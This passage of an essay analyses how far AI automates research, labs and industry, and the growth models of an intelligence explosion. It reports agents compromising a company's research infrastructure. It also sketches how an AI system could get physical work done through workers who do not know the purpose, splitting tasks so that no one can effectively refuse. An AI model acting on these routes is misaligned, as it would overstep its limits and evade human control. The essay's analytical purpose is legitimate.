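A stricter measure is the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is much closer to running the loop than what the code figure measures. People were still more closely involved in about three quarters of the work, and those supervising the rest could still say no. But the increase took only five months, so the August figure may already be well out of date.

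OpenAI instead estimates the share of tasks its agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, put the share at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

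These are percentages of the tasks that researchers gave to agents. They presumably withhold work they expect agents to fail at, so the 46% figure can't be read as a share of all research. The task lengths are estimates. In the September edition, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also found that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

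How much all this speeds up AI progress is harder to measure. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. When it tried to repeat the trial, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) thought this probably made its new estimates of the speed-up too low, since the people who gained most from AI were the most likely to decline. It concluded that developers had probably become faster with AI, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

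METR later sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

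If these estimates are roughly right, a company whose AI writes four fifths of its code is progressing about twice as fast as before, not five times as fast. This is probably because other things now limit its progress. OpenAI's researchers cite computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck once AI systems write code faster than people can read it.

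### Who chooses the question

People still choose most of the questions. In September OpenAI wrote that its staff decided what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to expand, halt or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This small fraction is weaker evidence that people choose the questions than it seems, because a plan that determines a year's work may be only a page long.

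Anthropic has tested how well its models perform once a person has set the goal. It gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026.

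In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

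There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving as well. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher went wrong, this does not mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers.

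Academic scientists keep more control over the research question. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who work at OpenAI, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked the model to suggest directions when they were exploring a field, but they typically supplied the specific question themselves and asked for help refining it. After about a third of requests, they followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. All of the scientists had signed up for an OpenAI research plan, so the figures exclude scientists who avoid AI.

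Anthropic argues that choosing questions may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again. That may be right about the speed of progress, but control depends less on how many hours people spend directing the work than on whether they can stop it. In 2026 they could. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The agents could not prevent the shutdown or the pause because they ran on the company's computers.

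### Laboratories that run themselves

To do experiments on physical materials, an AI system needs a way to mix, heat or measure them. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 used a robotic laboratory for this. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, by combining the cell's protein-making machinery with chemicals in small wells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the reagents, and the result was for one test protein in one kind of cell-free system.

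An older case shows what can go wrong at the next stage, interpreting the result. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The robots mixed and baked powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The software had misread many of the patterns, often mistaking known compounds with disordered atoms for new, ordered ones. It took human crystallographers to find these errors, whereas a proof checker would have caught the equivalent error in mathematics at once.

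There is a similar gap between predicting new materials and testing them. Generous and colleagues give the example of an AI system that predicted nearly 400,000 stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. These predictions were calculations, so someone still has to make each compound and find out whether it is useful.

AI systems are getting better at operating equipment. In Project Fetch, Anthropic had teams of people program an unfamiliar robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone and was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at every task the teams had completed. It still struggled to move the ball precisely, and the test did not include the harder problem of controlling the robot's individual movements.

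Some experiments will remain slow even if AI systems run them. A drug trial needs volunteers and has to wait to see whether patients recover. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect biology to rely more than AI research does on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Faster thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed and sometimes replace one with a simulation, but a simulation can only be as accurate as the measurements it is based on.

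### Factories, chips and electricity

Manufacturing was heavily automated long before language models. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics* (2025), counted 4.66 million industrial robots at work worldwide and 542,000 new installations in 2024, more than half of them in China. Most of these robots repeat a few movements in a space that engineers have arranged for them. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots with the lights off, sometimes for weeks at a time. People still design the line, deliver the parts and come in when something jams.

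Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina and contributed to the production of over 30,000 cars. The robots did only one task, at a fixed station. The most common hardware failure was in the robots' forearms, and people did the repairs.

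AI systems depend most directly on chip factories, which are highly automated but need skilled people to install and maintain their machines. Overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines, and hardly anyone is on the factory floor in normal operation. But in July 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced that its first Arizona factory would open a year late because it could not find enough workers skilled at installing the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come from a single Dutch company, ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers, including the German company Zeiss for mirrors.

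Electricity supply is slow to expand for more ordinary reasons. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), building a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Anthropic accepts that chip fabrication and grid expansion, rather than intelligence, could be what limits AI progress. Its researchers' work already uses a lot of chips and electricity, as does the work of OpenAI's researchers, who ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

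Construction of military equipment can fall far behind ideas. The United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, worry that AI will find ways to defeat such systems faster than anyone can modify them. Their concern is about defence, but the same delay would hold back an AI system that had designed a much better weapon or factory and needed somebody to build it.

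### Tacit knowledge and repairs

Robots could presumably do much of this work if someone could tell them exactly how, but much of the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins documented this in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was public and the scientists were experts, but none built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and often neither side knew which detail had made the difference.

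A language model that has read every paper on lasers is in much the same position as those scientists. It also has no record of what an experienced technician notices, such as the sound of a pump shortly before it fails. Workers in chip factories and power stations have a great deal of such knowledge, and companies keep secret much of what their staff have written down.

Tacit knowledge need not be a permanent barrier, because machines also acquire skills that nobody can put into words. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamas, 2026) calls this "tacit machine knowledge" and argues that companies will innovate by combining it with human tacit knowledge. A robot can learn from recordings of skilled workers or from its own mistakes. Once one robot has learned to replace a bearing, its owner can copy the skill to every robot with the same body. But collecting the data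 will take time and will at first require the cooperation of workers, who may not want to train their replacements.

People tend to overlook the maintenance that AI hardware needs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a large training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software restarted the training with almost no help, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. But the software only worked around broken parts, which technicians still had to replace.

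Roughly a third of those stoppages came from faulty chips. At that rate, about 5% or 6% of the chips would fail in a year, so a data centre without technicians would run a little worse each month as long as it had electricity and cooling. The electricity and cooling would probably fail much sooner, because they depend on fuel deliveries, water treatment and crews who repair power lines after storms. An AI system cut off from human help might therefore have some months to replace the people it had lost, but it could not keep running indefinitely with the robots of 2026.

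### Human hands under AI direction

An AI system can get physical work done without good robots by telling people what to do. A worker with a camera and an earpiece could show the system a broken machine and follow its instructions one step at a time. The worker would supply eyes, fingers and common sense, guided by the system's expertise. The Ginkgo experiment worked a little like this, since people prepared the materials for experiments that GPT-5 had designed. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of a rapid expansion of industry, before robots take over the physical work.

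This would weaken, but not remove, the protection that tacit knowledge gives people. Some skills, such as fine welding, take years of practice that good instructions cannot replace. In many other jobs, the scarce skill is knowing which parts to replace and in what order, and an AI system could provide that knowledge to anyone willing to work.

The workers would not need to know what the work was for. During the Second World War, young women with little scientific training operated the machines that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They watched dials and turned knobs, and nobody told them they were helping to make an atomic bomb. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the site, recalled in *The Road to Trinity* (1987) that in a production contest they beat the scientists who had developed the machines, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

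Strictly, a party that relies on human workers does not control the loop, because the workers could refuse. But they can refuse effectively only if they understand what they are part of and can act together. An AI system that split a project among thousands of contractors, each with a harmless-looking task, would still need people but would depend very little on any one of them.

### How slowly the world adopts new technology

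Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the whole process will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that adoption limits the speed of the whole process. For example, factory owners at first put electric motors where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

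Narayanan and Kapoor expect particular caution wherever mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is software from Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in some cases it was "predicting" what the doctor already knew. Failures like this are hard to find except through slow testing in real use. They also expect many people to move into jobs that consist of specifying, supervising and checking what AI systems do.

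The evidence from laboratories and factories mostly supports them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that benchmark results may not translate into real productivity, and that most existing benchmarks test software engineering and neglect other parts of research. Even at Anthropic, most employees in the earlier survey used Claude all the time but said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

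The best reply is that a party trying to control the loop needs only its own researchers, laboratories and factories to adopt AI, not the rest of the world. AI companies adopt their own products very quickly because they have the expertise, face few rules about internal use and can measure the results. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, about eight months later, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Electrification, by comparison, took forty years, partly because factories had to be rebuilt. A new factory designed for AI systems from the start would avoid that delay.

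This reply works for research and software but is much weaker for the physical steps, because an AI company cannot make its own lithography machines just by reorganising its staff. It would have to buy from slow-moving suppliers or learn to do what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably wrong about how fast AI can change the organisations that build it, but right, for now, about the industries those organisations depend on. A government could speed up those industries by waiving rules and paying for construction, but concrete would still take time to set and technicians would still take time to learn.

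Income is less of a technical problem. Agents can already earn and spend money, but people or companies own the accounts, and customers and investors pay for the chips. As long as an AI system has to buy things from people, anyone who controls its funding can limit what it does.

### The loop step by step

| Step | Automation in late 2026 | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Low to moderate: AI systems suggest ideas and next steps | Setting goals, choosing what to fund, deciding when to stop |
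| Theory | Very high in mathematics, partial in other sciences | Checking that a formal statement means what it should, supplying data |
| Experiment | High in AI research, low to moderate in physical laboratories | Preparing materials, repairing equipment, checking results, volunteering for trials |
| Instrument | Low: AI systems help to design and operate instruments | Making optics, sensors and precision parts |
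| Design | High for software, moderate for physical products | Reviewing code, testing prototypes |
| Manufacture | High for repeated tasks in prepared settings, low for installation and repair | Mining, construction, maintenance, chip-making skills, electricity supply |
| Use | High inside AI companies, low to moderate elsewhere | Supervising, taking legal responsibility, changing how organisations work |
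| Income | Low | Buying, lending, investing and paying taxes |

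## How fast could an automated loop pull ahead of one run by people?

If AI systems took over AI research completely, progress might become ten times as fast within a year and a half, or it might gradually slow down. Economists know roughly what would determine the outcome but cannot yet measure it well enough to say which is more likely. Chip factories, power stations and robots would take longer to multiply, perhaps doubling about once a year.

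### Why Intel did not run away

Technologies have long helped to improve themselves without any such acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, which then ran the software used to design the next ones. Naam argues that such an organisation is already much more intelligent than any person and constantly works on improving its own tools. Yet the time Intel's chips took to double in power stayed at roughly two years.

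An equation that economists use for innovation helps to explain this. If A is the quality of a technology and E is the research labour devoted to it, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which the technology improves. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. More labour raises this rate, and every improvement already made lowers it.

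Better chips saved Intel's engineers time but did not produce more engineers. With a fixed number of engineers, growth would have slowed with each doubling, so the industry kept hiring. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Because people remained the limiting input, Intel's history is weak evidence about a loop that could produce its own researchers. This argument is less complete for chips than for software, because Intel also had to build a costly new factory for each generation, however large its design team was.

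### When AI systems are the researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues apply the same equation to AI software, with the number of chips held fixed. If an improvement halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Under full automation, research labour is therefore proportional to software quality, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

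dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a percentage growth rate of

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down as the software improves now depends on the exponent λ − β. The two parameters are usually compared as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises because the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls.

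In one worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues, who constructed the example, set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of AI training.

For comparison, if λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

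| Doubling | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. With r at 1.39, they take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. With r at 0.8, they take more than six years, and progress slows to less than a third of its original speed. The improvement would still be enormous, but rivals and governments would have far longer to react.

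The accelerating case cannot continue for long, because if doubling times kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much AI can improve before then.

### How well anyone can measure r

The values in the example are averages from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend well below 1, so the data do not rule out a slowdown.

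The estimates also have known biases. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each field, which may count too many or too few. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress they attribute to better software probably came from more chips, which would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and this would make r look too low.

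The λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that extra researchers duplicate one another's work and set λ no higher than 1. If λ falls to 1 and β to 0.72, which keeps r at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. An error in r would matter much more.

### Millions of researchers

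The 4.5-month starting point comes from a period when people did much of the research. The example therefore assumes that AI researchers, as a group, start out no more productive than the people they replace, although there could be a great many of them.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stand in for a researcher's working day. The workforce is then

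10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for the number of tokens per working day to be ten times higher or lower gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ only thousands.

This calculation assumes that AI systems match top researchers, cost no more to run than today's systems, and use all the chips that now serve the company's customers. An expert-level system might need much more computing time for each task. But even 1% of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers working day and night, so progress could jump as soon as automation was complete, before any feedback.

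The workforce would then grow as the software became more efficient. Partly because of better chips, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task. At those rates, the workforce would take between eight months and two years to grow a hundredfold. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

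### Whether progress is already feeding on itself

People still do part of the work, so the model of full automation does not yet apply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for the present stage. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more people or chips. This requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

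return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point gain on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

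The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, although each new model seems to help research more than the last.

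Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They also cite a newer estimate by Ho that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If this were right and nothing else changed, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% implied by the staff's estimate. Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

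### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If thinking and experimenting are both necessary, a shortage of experiments can cancel out almost any amount of extra thinking. Suppose that research output is

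R = 2 / (1/E + 1/X)

where E is research labour and X is computing power for experiments. With both at 1, R is also 1. If E rises to a million while X stays the same, R rises only to just under 2.

That formula assumes labour and experiments are poor substitutes. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips. The answer depended on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for a given experiment but also lead to larger models, which need larger experiments. If small experiments are informative enough, researchers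 can replace many large tests with careful thought. They already use small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out, and AI researchers could work on improving those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Fixed chips might hold back progress in another way. Some ideas are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when there is plenty of computing power and relatively small ones when there is little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

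C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is computing power for training. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, and after that they add nothing. If AI is even partly like this, a company that can no longer get more chips will eventually stall, however many AI researchers it has.

### Research that has to happen in order

Millions of researchers are useful only if there are millions of useful things to do at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to make robots faster. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and then probably go through several more rounds, each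 building on what they learned in the last.

The standard equation ignores this, so in it a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully go on at once. Tools for dividing and combining work, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result still holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

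AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies share knowledge, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects training varied models to become easier.

Nobody has measured the point at which adding more AI agents stops helping research. Trammell proposes finding it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem. Until someone does this, the figure of 20 million researchers is mainly a measure of a company's computing power. Their combined effect could be far smaller than the number implies.

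### The time between rounds

A company has to finish one AI system before that system can help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round this loop its generation time. He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but the steps in AI research can last months.

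Ord shows that the infinite growth in the standard equation comes from treating improvement as continuous. If each round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date, so progress stays finite no matter how much each round adds. To get a true singularity, generation times would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, with AI researchers running on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on:

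2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Real generation times probably cannot shrink that far. Redesigning the software through which a model uses its tools might take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Developing better methods for a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades.

Training time is a problem for Chan and colleagues' example. The largest training runs currently last three months or more, but the third doubling in the example takes less time than that. By the end, a single three-month run would have to deliver nearly four doublings, or more than a tenfold improvement. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would reduce the time needed to reach a given level of capability, but nobody knows how much time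 either method could save.

Ord thinks it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would speed up while AI systems were shortening each round, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds could not get any shorter, and later level off.

AI could improve fast enough to create a dangerous lead even without a singularity. If AI quality grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it would never become infinite, but it would rise more than 300-fold in a year. Ord warns that such growth would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

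### Tasks that stay with people

Suppose that AI systems do 90% of the work of AI research instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The whole process then becomes ten times as fast and no faster. If s is the share of the original working time that people still have to supply and AI systems do everything else m times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

A hundredfold speed-up would require the human share of the work to fall below 1%. Partial automation can therefore produce a large one-off gain, but the loop keeps accelerating only if AI systems continue to take over the remaining tasks.

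The same thing can happen among tasks that AI systems do well. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system until another part holds it back. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's computing capacity, further improvements to the code can at most double its speed.

The capabilities that help to improve algorithms are narrower than those that matter for the rest of the economy. AI systems learn fastest where answers are easy to check, so research on algorithms could accelerate while skill in biology, management or machine repair improved slowly. A company in this position would have extraordinary software but still need people for most of the loop. Narrow progress might then lead to broader progress, for instance if AI researchers discovered an algorithm that learned practical skills from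 very few examples.

### When several fields improve one another

The discussion so far assumes that the chips stay fixed, but better AI could also help design chips, and revenue from AI could buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as a network of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Automation activates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software speeds up chip design. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people invest part of that output in more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

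The grid gives a made-up example with two sectors. Each number is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in the column's sector raises the pace of improvement in the row's sector.

| | Better software | Better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software research | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pace of chip research | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Alone, neither sector could accelerate. Software's effect on itself is 0.8 and chips' effect on themselves is 0.7, and a sector by itself needs more than 1. The strength of the whole network is the grid's largest eigenvalue, a number that takes account of every route by which an improvement can come back to where it started. Here it is

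0.75 + √(0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.05

so the two sectors accelerate together. This is why a disappointing value of r for software would not settle the matter.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, it reached a singularity within six years. They found that hard-to-automate tasks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced quickly enough. Ord's objection applies here too, so the six years are better read as a rough period of rapid acceleration than as the time until anything becomes infinite. The result also depends on fully automating software research, which nobody had done by late 2026.

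The economic loop depends on customers and investors. A company that relied on it might therefore grow faster than one that used only its own chips, but it would need more cooperation from other people.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, gives odds for three loops, assuming that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that people do nothing to slow it down.

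| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% |

The figure for chip technology starts from an r of about 5 for all the resources that went into improving chips. People's labour accounts for perhaps 60% of that, which gives 3. Forethought then doubles this to 6 because better chips also let companies train more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because ideas are getting harder to find. The odds are still only 65%, partly because experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits.

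If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, so r for chip production is 1 even before anyone improves the robots. Any improvement would push r above 1, unless raw materials became scarce faster than technology could compensate. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

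Human population growth is an example of r above 1, because larger populations produced more food and more ideas about how to produce it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. That acceleration has ended, mainly because people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. An owner of robots, however, could keep using their output to make more robots.

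The odds rise from software to factories because physical production seems less likely to run into diminishing returns. But r determines only whether each doubling is faster than the last, and the first doubling takes far longer for a chip factory than for software efficiency.

### Robots and factories

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly physical production could follow. Davidson and Hadshar think that people working under AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In their breakdown, AI guidance makes each worker about twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and twice as many people do manual work, many of them presumably having lost office jobs to AI. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

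Robots then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if all mental work were automated, robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year using current physical technology. The next stage they expect is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build things to order, but this is much more speculative because nobody has built such machines.

Industry is expected to start later and accelerate more slowly than AI research. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, whereas robot technology may take one to four years per doubling. Each round of the industrial loop also takes longer, because robots have to physically build new robots before the new ones can help.

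In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from American industrial data. He uses input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, including inputs such as steel, electricity and machinery. From these he estimates how fast the whole system could produce a second copy of itself if labour were free and unlimited. In Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post AGI growth*, the main result is that the system doubles roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The world economy, growing at about 3% a year, takes around 23 years to double.

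The two estimates agree, which is some reassurance that annual doubling is not absurd. But both assume machines that can do everything industrial workers do, including the installation and repair work that robots still could not do in 2026.

Politics could slow progress further. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A government that feared falling behind might overrule such opposition, so it may not be a permanent limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assessed nine objections to explosive economic growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still thought high confidence in such growth was unjustified.

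A party's starting size matters as much as its growth rate. If a company controlled machines equal to a thousandth of the world's industry and doubled them every year, it would take ten years to match what the rest of the world has now. If it could direct a tenth of existing industry, it would take just over three. A company could therefore gain a large lead in software in a year or two, but a comparable lead in physical production would take much longer unless it first gained the use of other people's factories.

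## Could the leader outgrow everyone else, or would rivals copy it?

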